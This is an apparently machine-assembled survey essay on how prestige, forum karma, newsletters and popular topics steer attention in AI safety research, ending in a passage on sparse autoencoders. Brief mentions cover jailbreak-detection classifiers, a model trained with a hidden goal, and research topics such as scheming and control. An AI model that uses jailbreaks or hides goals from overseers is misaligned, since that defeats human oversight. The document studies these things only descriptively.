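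Lau and Lau's companion project, *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, found that institutions with higher-ranked computer science departments tended to have more disruptive papers at four AI conferences from 2020 to 2024, with a correlation of 0.42. But after cleaning, their data included less than a quarter of the papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted in those years.

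Somewhat better evidence suggests that university papers are more unusual. Liang and colleagues measured how rarely other papers combine the same references, and found that university papers combined references in more unusual ways, even after adjusting for team size, the authors' experience and subfield. Readers who look mainly at company papers would probably see fewer attempts to connect distant subjects, though an unusual combination isn't necessarily a good idea.

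### Experiments that hide the authors' names

Peer review experiments can separate the effect of a name from the quality of the work, because some reviewers see a paper with the authors' names and others see the same paper without them. Comparisons of published papers can't fully do this, because readers see both the name and the work.

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM). Each of 500 submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. For a paper from a top company, this would raise a 30 per cent chance of a positive recommendation to 47 per cent.

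Before reviewing, the reviewers had also looked through the submissions and bid for the ones they wanted. Reviewers who could see authors' names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies. Bidding is much closer to triage than reviewing is, because people choose from a long list before reading the papers.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Tomkins and colleagues measured quality by the scores of reviewers who could not see the names, but such scores are noisy. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that this noise can make reviewers look biased when they are not. If papers from top companies really are better, and the blind scores capture only part of the difference, reviewers who can see the names may appear to favour companies when they are only recognising quality that the blind scores missed.

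An experiment that uses a single paper avoids this problem because the quality is the same in every condition. For *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior researcher. Among those who agreed to review before seeing any name, 23 per cent recommended rejection when the manuscript named only Smith, 48 per cent when it named neither author and 65 per cent when it named only Inoua. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith.

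So the famous name helped the paper, and the unknown one hurt it. But this was one paper in one field, and a Nobel prize is a much stronger signal than a job at a well-known laboratory.

Evidence from machine learning suggests a smaller effect. ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2022), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, compared 5,027 submissions from before and after the change. The scores of the most prestigious authors fell, but many of their papers were still good enough to be accepted, and the effect on acceptance was not significant. The study was not randomised, and the conference changed in other ways over the same years.

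Hiding the names doesn't always work, because reviewers can often find the preprint online. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) used ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 to test whether posting a preprint before review helped a paper. They found at most a small benefit, which was not significantly larger for highly cited authors or top institutions. If reviewers looked up the authors and favoured famous ones, those groups should have gained more. But many reviewers may never have looked, in which case the study is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the names.

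Reviewers have to read the papers they are given, and most have several weeks to do so. Someone scanning a list of new preprints has much less information to judge by, so an institution's name probably influences which papers they open more than it influences a review. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on this with alignment researchers.

### How much of the attention companies have earned

The history of the citation gap suggests that companies earned much of their lead over universities. Färber and Tampakis found that company and university papers from 2012 averaged nearly the same number of citations. The gap appeared in 2013 and was widest for papers from 2015, when company papers averaged about 300 citations and university papers averaged 21. Google and Microsoft were already famous in 2012, so fame alone can't explain the change. The timing fits the spread of deep learning, which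 favors researchers with large datasets and plenty of computing power. In electrical engineering, company papers had no advantage over university papers.

Companies also hire people whose work is already popular. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university. Researchers who moved to industry would probably have been cited more than average even if they had stayed at universities.

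The effect of moving to a company is less clear. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact after they move, which is hard to explain if a company's name brings many citations by itself. An earlier study, which Färber and Tampakis cite, found that citations rose at first. Company secrecy could also hide a benefit from the name if it leads researchers to publish less of their best work.

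Some company papers are widely cited because people use what the papers describe. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a software library from Meta that many machine learning researchers use and cite. Such papers deserve the attention, but it is no reason to expect the same company's next paper to be good.

Prestige bias could still contribute to the gap. The WSDM and finance experiments show that names can change how experts judge a paper and which papers they choose to read. Even a small effect could grow through cumulative advantage. Most plausibly, better resources, talented staff and useful tools account for most of the gap, and famous names add to it by an amount that nobody has measured.

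When researchers are deciding what to read, an author's employer is most useful to know if the paper's claims depend on access to frontier models or knowledge of how a company trains them. It is much less useful for a mathematical argument or a policy proposal, which researchers can produce without that access or knowledge.

### The risks that company papers leave out

Choosing papers by employer also affects which subjects a reader sees. Strauss and colleagues searched the generative AI papers they had collected for work on the risks of models already in use, including misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, copyright and factual errors. 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers mentioned any of these. About one university paper in 70 dealt with misinformation, compared with one company paper in 190. Research on ethics and bias also made up a larger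 share of the universities' work than of the companies'.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company gains little by publishing evidence that its products cause harm. They also blame a concern with existential risk, which they think draws attention to the model itself and away from the products built on it. Many alignment researchers would defend those priorities. Most researchers who could study deployed products independently work at universities, but the companies hold the data they need.

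The gap between 4 and 6 per cent is small, and both figures depend on the keywords the team chose. About 1.6 per cent of company papers dealt with one risk on the list, hallucinations and other errors of fact or code, which is twice the share at universities. Customers notice these faults, so companies have a commercial reason to study them.

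## Forum votes and newsletters in the safety community

Citation counts are a poor guide to forum posts, so readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum rely on karma instead. Karma appears beside a post's title within hours and also affects how many people see the title.

### How a post reaches the front page

LessWrong gives stronger votes to users with more karma, which is the total number of points their posts and comments have earned. According to a wiki page by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from a user with 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote, worth one point from a newcomer, six at 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. A post with 30 karma may therefore have received votes from 30 newcomers or strong votes from three users with 25,000 karma.

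The LessWrong FAQ, parts of which date from 2019, asks users to upvote what they want to see more of. It describes a front page that balances karma against age, using the formula of the technology site Hacker News. The best-known version of that formula is

score = (p − 1) / (t + 2)^1.8,

where p is the post's points and t its age in hours. A day-old post with 101 points scores 0.28, about the same as a two-hour-old post with four or five points. LessWrong may use a different exponent, and may have changed the page since, but any formula of this kind gives a new post only a short time to attract votes before it drops out of sight.

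Moderators also review every new post and give Frontpage status to those that are relevant to the site's main interests, are not about recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. The front page hides the rest, called Personal blogposts, unless a reader chooses to see them. An essay urging support for a current AI bill could therefore start with far fewer readers than an equally good technical post.

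The moderators curate a Frontpage post about three times a week. Curated posts stay at the top of the homepage for a while and go out by email. In January 2025 the mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened the email, so a few staff members could put a post in front of 15,000 people.

### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, and the two sites share a database. According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, everything on the forum automatically appears on LessWrong too. A LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it.

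In 2021 the Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment without review. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, working professionally on alignment is not enough to qualify for membership, even for people who do excellent work. The site is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's research. Non-members can submit posts, but may wait a few days for a decision.

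*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes a PhD student in interpretability who applied twice in 2020 and got no reply. The student had co-written a post on the forum but could not answer comments on it. A moderator responded only after a co-author, who was already a member, got in touch privately. The forum has since made it easier for non-members to submit work.

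The Alignment Forum has its own karma total, which LessWrong shows next to the ordinary one. It is probably the better guide to a technical post because it comes from a smaller, more specialised group. But the group admits people whose work its members already like, so they may all have the same blind spots.

### The yearly review

Every winter, LessWrong users vote again on posts that are at least a year old. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* presents this as a break from "chasing the sweet taste of karma" and a chance to ask whether a post turned out to be valuable. Users nominate posts, review them, and then vote on those with at least one review.

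| Year of posts | Posts published | Nominated | Reached the final stage | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | not given |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

About one post in 30 reached the final stage of the 2022 and 2023 Reviews, and about one in 25 did in 2024. The 2023 and 2024 figures count only posts with a positive vote total as reaching that stage. The figures come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

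The weight of a vote in the review also depends on the voter's karma. Votes from users with at least 1,000 karma used to count three times as much as everyone else's. Since the review of 2023's posts, the site has multiplied each vote by the user's strong-vote power, so most long-term users' votes count eight or nine times as much as a complete newcomer's. The organisers made the change even though they consider karma "a pretty messy indicator" of judgement.

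### How well karma agrees with later votes

After the first LessWrong review, which covered posts from 2018, a user calculated the correlation between posts' karma and their review votes. It was 0.355, which means karma accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in votes. Without one post that people had heavily downvoted because of its author, the correlation was 0.425, and karma accounted for 18 per cent. Karma's correlation with the posts' final ranks was a little stronger, at 0.46, accounting for 21 per cent of the variation in rank.

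The comparison covered only about 75 posts, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.14 to 0.54. Users who plotted the results saw a fairly steady relationship up to about 150 karma and hardly any above that. Some suspected an information cascade among the most popular posts, while others blamed three outliers. LessWrong also introduced strong votes in June 2018, so posts from the two halves of the year earned karma under different rules.

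The correlation may understate how well karma tracks value. LessWrong had 1,703 posts in 2018, and the comparison left out all the ones that nobody nominated. A post with little karma got in only if somebody remembered it fondly, so most of the weak and unnoticed posts were missing. Statisticians have a standard correction for such a restricted sample:

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Here r is the correlation in the sample, R is the correlation among all posts, and u is the spread of karma among all posts divided by its spread in the sample. For illustration, if karma varied twice as much among all posts as in the sample, a correlation of 0.355 would be corrected to 0.60.

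The correlation may also be inflated. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review, and their votes had also counted most toward the posts' original karma. They tended to vote on posts they had read, which were more often those that karma had kept on the front page. Some reviewers also consider karma directly. One reviewer of a 2024 post thought its advice was obvious and would not normally have voted for it, but did so partly because it had 241 upvotes.

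LessWrong has published rankings for later reviews, but nobody seems to have repeated the calculation with them. The posts with the most karma in 2024 included an album of songs, with 590 points, and a collection of emails from a lawsuit against OpenAI, with 548. Neither appears to have received the review it needed to reach the final vote. The site's developers don't assume that popular posts will do well, and they added prediction markets on whether each post with more than 100 karma would finish in its year's top 50.

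The EA Forum held a similar vote, the Decade Review, in which users scored old posts from −9 to +9. *Karma Police* compared posts' ranks in that vote with their ranks by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47, which accounts for 22 per cent of the variation. The calculation used the top 150 posts in the Decade Review and the top 371 by karma. Any post on the first list that was missing from the second was given a karma rank of 1,000. More than half were missing, so most of the data points share an invented rank, and a different one would have changed the correlation.

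Someone who had read the 371 posts with the most karma would have missed over half of the Decade Review's favourites. The Decade Review was imperfect too, since voters had many posts to get through and some influential work wasn't on the list.

The EA Forum later asked users to mark the most valuable posts of the past year and listed those with the least karma relative to their number of marks. But *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated* reports that few people took part and that the page showed them the posts in order of karma. Another user compared karma with a researcher's estimates of the impact of eight prize-winning posts and found a correlation of 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few posts.

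### How an early vote changes the final score

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether people copy the votes they see. They worked with a news site similar to Reddit and randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

When researchers gave a comment a fake upvote, the next person to see it was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25 per cent higher on average. A fake downvote attracted some further downvotes, but more people upvoted the comment to correct it, and its final score was not reliably lower.

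An early vote could raise a score by drawing in more voters or by changing their opinions. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the fake votes increased turnout, but the team found little sign that these votes attracted a different kind of voter. Voters also became more likely to upvote, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

Copying also depended on the subject. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that it occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology, or general news. Copying may therefore be weaker for technical alignment posts than for posts about the community's politics, although nobody has explained the pattern.

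If LessWrong users behave similarly, a single early vote could raise a score from 40 to 50, so a gap of that size is not a good reason to choose one post over another. One early vote is much less likely to explain a gap between 40 and 200.

Unlike LessWrong, which uses scores to order posts, that site did not use them to order comments. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, where, as on LessWrong, a higher score brings a better position. The researchers gave random votes to new posts and comments and checked the scores four days later.

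Among 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11 per cent on average and a downvote lowered it by 5 per cent. Among 96,486 comments, an upvote made no clear difference to the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37 per cent. Users did not correct the unfair downvotes on comments, perhaps because few people see a comment once an early downvote has moved it down the page.

Both experiments used single votes of equal weight, but on LessWrong one early strong vote from a veteran user can add or remove ten points or more. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, an EA Forum user complains that a couple of heavy downvotes can quickly bury a reasonable comment.

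Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, worked out when later voters would undo such early accidents. In their model, each person gives a rating between 0 and 1 that mixes their private opinion, r, with the average so far. The weight on the average, λ, differs from person to person. After many ratings, the average settles at

μ − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − E[λ]),

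where μ is the average private opinion. If people who like an item are as easily swayed as people who don't, the covariance is zero and the rating corrects itself. Suppose instead that half the readers privately rate a post at 0.9 and put a weight of only 0.2 on the average, while the other half rate it at 0.5 and put a weight of 0.6 on it. The true average is 0.70, but the rating settles at about 0.77 however many people vote, because the doubters defer more than the enthusiasts.

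Kontalexi and colleagues also found that if a person's weight depends on the current average as well, the first few raters can largely determine the result. Karma is a running total rather than an average, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But the effect of early votes is probably harder to correct on a forum, because most people stop looking at a post before many later votes can arrive.

Votes also affect what people write. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They randomly upvoted new questions from some of 22,856 users. Over the next four weeks, 18.4 per cent of the users who received an upvote answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3 per cent of the others. A second upvote had no further effect. Part of the effect came from visibility, since upvoted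 questions were more likely to get an answer, and people who received help seemed more willing to give it. An alignment researcher whose first post gets no upvotes may likewise be a little less likely to write a second.

A forum could try to remove the effects of position and earlier votes from its scores. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) describes a model that estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared at a different position or with an even split of earlier votes. To use this model, LessWrong would need records of where each post appeared when people voted on it.

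### The same post on two forums

Karma also depends on who is voting. In October 2025, a forum user compared the scores of 189 posts published on both the EA Forum and LessWrong between March and September. Since the text was the same, the EA Forum score served as a rough control for quality. The table shows the LessWrong karma that the user's model predicted for every 100 points on the EA Forum.

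| Subject | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks, forecasts and scenarios | 71 | 150 |
| AI safety: jobs, programmes and advice | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 80 |
| Choosing causes and maximising impact | 24 | 42 |
| Animal welfare, biosecurity and other causes | 11 | 34 |

Among AI safety posts, those about risks and scenarios gained the most from appearing on LessWrong. The user's summary ranks them first overall, but the estimate for productivity and rationality posts is slightly higher.

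The risks and scenarios category contained every AI safety post that was neither news nor a practical notice, so it probably mixed technical arguments with fiction and forecasts. The results don't show whether LessWrong prefers scenarios to experiments. The model also assumed that a post with no karma on one forum would have none on the other. The user warned that a few unusual posts strongly influenced the results. One of them, an announcement of a video about an AI scenario, had 243 points on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong. The user gave no margins of error.

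Even so, the gap between 150 and 34 is too large to ignore. A reader who compares karma across subjects is partly comparing how many of the site's users care about each subject.

Some subjects attract more votes because more people can follow them. Lizka and Ben, who worked on the EA Forum, argued that posts about the effective altruism community earned more karma than their value justified because nearly every user had an opinion on them. A difficult technical post has fewer qualified readers, however good it is. Lizka and Ben considered moving community posts to a separate tab and renaming the "Top" list to make clearer what karma measures.

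### The case for karma

Forum posts receive karma within hours, before anyone has cited or reviewed them, and voting takes readers almost no effort. The voters also know more about alignment than the average person sharing a paper on X.

Giving experienced users stronger votes may make karma more reliable. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), a study of votes on how online communities should run themselves, found that people on the edge of a community deferred most to the votes already visible. If the same is true of LessWrong, veterans' votes reflect more independent judgement. The weights also help with moderation, and one defender of the EA Forum's system agrees with most of the negative scores it produces.

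*Revisiting the karma system*, by contrast, argues that weighted votes on the EA Forum encourage groupthink by letting a few people decide what everyone sees. Users gain voting power by writing things that existing users like. Scores also rise over the years as more people acquire strong votes, so comparing the scores of a 2019 post and a 2026 post is misleading.

Another EA Forum user defended karma by saying that posts with high scores are usually good, while low scores are much less informative because low-scoring posts include specialist work that few people could judge. The Decade Review supports the claim about low scores, since so many of its favourites were outside the top 371. The claim about high scores is plausible, but nobody has tested it independently of the forum's own voters.

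Karma has a correlation of about 0.4 with later votes. If its correlation with quality were the same, it would still be useful for triage. Karma is therefore a reasonable way to find something worth reading, but readers who know a subject well have little reason to skip a technical post on it because its karma is low.

### Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter

Newsletters rely on one person's judgement instead of a crowd's. Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, summarising new work and adding opinions on it with some help from other contributors. In one week that year it gained 112 subscribers, most of them from a single tweet recommending it. After a year it had 889 subscribers, which Shah estimated was more than the number of researchers in the field. *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* gives a later figure of 2,443.

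Shah wanted an article to contain something new and decent evidence that it was true or useful. Because of the novelty requirement, the newsletter would usually leave out replications of earlier results. Shah was also doing triage, and could decide whether to include an item in about five minutes.

At first, Shah tried to cover nearly all the good work in a few areas. As the literature grew, the newsletter became more selective, and Shah chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own view of alignment. Good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, was often missing because Shah found it hard to understand. A subscriber could easily have concluded that little was happening in that area.

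Shah warned subscribers not to treat inclusion in the newsletter as an evaluation of a paper. Other researchers would have picked quite different papers, and Shah almost always thought better of an unimpressive paper after talking to its authors. A paper could also be important even if most alignment researchers did not need to know its contents.

The newsletter's effect on its readers is uncertain. In a survey after three years, about 65 people gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5, and many said it helped them keep up with work published outside the Alignment Forum. But people who liked it were probably more likely to answer. Shah was unsure of its impact after the first year, and two more years had not made him more certain.

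Email statistics suggest that Shah's newsletter sent few people to the original papers. About 39 per cent of subscribers (roughly 950 people) opened a typical issue, and 4 per cent (roughly 100) clicked a link. Shah had moved towards longer summaries that explained a paper's main ideas, so many subscribers may have felt no need to read the paper itself. For those subscribers, the newsletter influenced what they believed about a paper more than whether they read it.

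Shah considered the danger that everyone in the field would adopt a belief because it appeared in the newsletter, but thought this likely only for big ideas that came up repeatedly. The most likely example was Shah's scepticism about the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture remained common among researchers. The latest issue of the newsletter's podcast listed on MyPodcastData is number 173, from July 2022.

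### Newer digests

LessWrong's email of curated posts has far more subscribers than Shah's newsletter had, but it includes only posts from the site, on any subject. Its moderators choose posts that seem especially well written, insightful or important. The EA Forum's Digest also features posts from the forum, and its editors are more selective about community posts because karma voting favours them.

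Zvi Mowshowitz has published long commentaries on AI news since 2023, on LessWrong and elsewhere, and was still writing them in November 2026. They cover new models, politics and research, and include his opinions throughout. The first weekly issue ranked 194th out of 214 in LessWrong's review of posts from 2023. A low rank is unsurprising for a news digest, because the vote is on lasting value.

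None of these digests seems to have published data on how it changes what alignment researchers read. The closest evidence is that economics papers received more downloads when they were listed first in NBER's weekly email. A safety newsletter's editor could test for the same effect by sending subscribers the same items in different random orders and counting the clicks.

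## Which safety subjects receive attention

Conference papers on AI safety cluster in a few subjects. Since 2019, the three large machine learning conferences have accepted 24 times as many papers on interpretability as on agent foundations. Social signals could have caused this imbalance by drawing researchers towards popular subjects, but so could money, convenience or the merits of the work.

### What the conferences accept

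These counts and the earlier yearly totals come from the same classification of conference papers. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted all 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
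| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) | 164 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
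| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (preventing harm even from a model with bad aims) | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave, for study) | 5 |
| Biological risk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

The six largest subjects account for 89 per cent of the papers. Three quarters of the papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly reflect recent work. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities started from almost nothing, so these subjects may have grown fast even where their totals are small.

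Some of the smallest numbers are probably too low, because the classification gave each paper only one subject. If researchers train a model to deceive people and then examine its internal workings, their paper could belong under model organisms, scheming or interpretability. The classification also put explainable AI outside safety, although the line between it and interpretability is blurred. People who write about governance or AI welfare also have little reason to send their work to a machine learning conference.

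The most common subject differs in other samples of the literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from before November 2023, found by searching two databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. A search for "robust" naturally finds many papers about noisy data, and the review excluded forums and most preprints.

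No recent count of forum posts by subject seems to exist. Kirchner and colleagues mapped a collection of forum posts and arXiv papers in 2022, and roughly a third of the items (988 of about 2,850) fell in the cluster on foundations. Agent foundations made up about 1 per cent of the conference papers. The cluster is several years older and covered more than agent foundations, but the difference in definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

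Interpretability is prominent on company websites but does not dominate them. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts from its alignment team, 39 from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, 35 from the interpretability team and 30 on societal impacts. The interpretability team also publishes on Transformer Circuits, so its total output is higher.

All these figures measure what people wrote, not what they read. To find out whether interpretability gets more attention than it merits, one could check whether interpretability papers are cited more than other papers with similar review scores. Much of the data is already available, because the classification links every safety paper to its page on OpenReview, where ICLR publishes reviewers' scores.

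### Who writes the papers

About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with retrievable text had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. That share fell from about one in three before 2026 to about one in six in 2026. The dedicated organisations have published more each year, but everyone else's output has grown faster.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind 42. The method favoured non-profit organisations over companies, so Mila's total is probably too high relative to the companies' totals. Counting every paper with at least one author from the organisation puts the companies ahead, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

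Even MATS led only 2 per cent of the papers, so no single organisation determines the balance of subjects through its own output. A famous laboratory could still do so by influencing what outsiders work on. But outsiders may be pursuing interests they already had, since many machine learning researchers worked on robustness or explaining models before turning to safety. Nobody seems to have checked whether outsiders shift towards the subjects that laboratories promoted a year or so earlier, as they should if laboratories influence them.

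### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and harms that AI already causes. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers out of 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted safety and ethics keywords in each paper and labelled 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers combined.

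They then linked co-authors in a network, leaving out anyone with only one paper. The network's homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group, was 83.1 per cent. It would be about 50 per cent if the two groups were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random.

The 83.1 per cent figure exaggerates the divide, because the labels come from the same papers as the ties. Someone with only safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, so every tie between the groups must involve an author with both kinds of paper. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each of these mixed authors to the nearer group. Authors with both kinds of paper make up 51 per cent of the network, so the two communities don't appear to be isolated from each other.

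Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and found that chance could not explain the homophily, the tendency of co-authors to have the same label. But shuffling also breaks the link between people's labels and the papers they wrote together, so it doesn't correct for joint papers giving co-authors the same label. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

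The study's abstract also attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics to 5 per cent of papers, but the underlying results are about authors, not papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of collaborators linking the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was 86.4 per cent, so these people connect almost everybody, whatever their subject. The difference was larger for the share of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other, which was 16.9 per cent with the real labels and 21.5 per cent with shuffled ones.

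A smaller study, still in draft, mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and chains of co-authorship linked more than 95 per cent of the authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were better connected to other institutions. People with several affiliations made up less than 10 per cent of all authors but more than 60 per cent of the authors who most often linked others.

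That last result partly reflects how many papers each person has in the sample. Someone with only one paper can't link separate groups, because all their co-authors are already connected to one another. They also have fewer chances to appear under two employers. Universities may also look more central than they are, because people on training programmes such as MATS sometimes list their university as their affiliation.

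The researchers chose the 200 papers by hand. They started with landmark papers, followed X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, searched for prominent researchers on Google Scholar, and checked the result against four reading lists. Because they used social signals to select the sample, it can't show which papers those signals missed.

Both studies show who works together, not who reads whom. A governance researcher may read everything Anthropic publishes without writing a paper with its staff, and the network will show no tie between them. Two people on a paper with 100 authors have a tie even if neither has read anything else by the other. Companies may look isolated because secrecy makes outside collaboration difficult, even while the whole field reads their papers.

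Citations come closer than co-authorship to recording what people read, though people often cite papers that had little influence on them. Roytburg and Miller accept that citations could reveal influence that co-authorship misses, but consider citations too noisy. Records of what people open and download would be better than either.

### How sparse autoencoders became popular

The history of sparse autoencoders shows how hard it is to separate the effect of attention from the effect of evidence. Sparse autoencoders are tools for finding recognisable concepts inside a neural network. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Each position in a list is a neuron, and researchers often found that a single neuron responded to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a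 combination of neurons for each concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets the penalty for using more of them. Researchers then check which texts activate each entry, hoping to find a single concept. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues converted lists of 2,304 numbers from a small Google model into lists of 73,728, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

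Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a very small language model. Another group published similar work at about the same time, and between them the two groups found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI scaled it to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also began publishing progress updates, inspired by Anthropic's monthly ones. One of the team's two main goals was to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models.

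By early 2025, sparse autoencoders had been "the hot topic" of the field for a year and a half, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Growth in this research is hard to measure because the database Scopus evidently misses much of it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus for "mechanistic interpretability", the branch of research that includes sparse autoencoders, and found three publications from 2022, nine from 2023 and 23 from 2024. But Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders alone, most of them from 2024 or later.

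Some insiders had doubts early on. In a note on LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) warned that the reconstructions were poor. Replacing a model's activations with them usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability didn't realise this, partly because papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. The note received about 90 points.

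### The negative results and what came after

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of detecting information in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders seemed promising for some tasks, such as spotting faults in a dataset, but simple alternatives achieved similar results. The researchers wrote in the February preprint that there had been "surprisingly few negative results" until then.

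In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's safety training), and tested the classifiers on unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect. A classifier that used one entry from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples.

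The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* describes an exercise in which researchers tried to discover a hidden goal in a specially trained model. Sparse autoencoders were among the most effective of the eight techniques used. One person involved later pointed out that a simple search by meaning had also worked well, which made the success less impressive.

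Korznikov and colleagues then raised more doubts about sparse autoencoders. They compared ordinary ones with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or restricted how far those parts could move from them. The restricted versions scored almost as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better for editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). These results are a problem for the usual tests, but they don't prove that sparse autoencoders learn nothing. In one restricted version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to a real concept at right angles to that starting direction.

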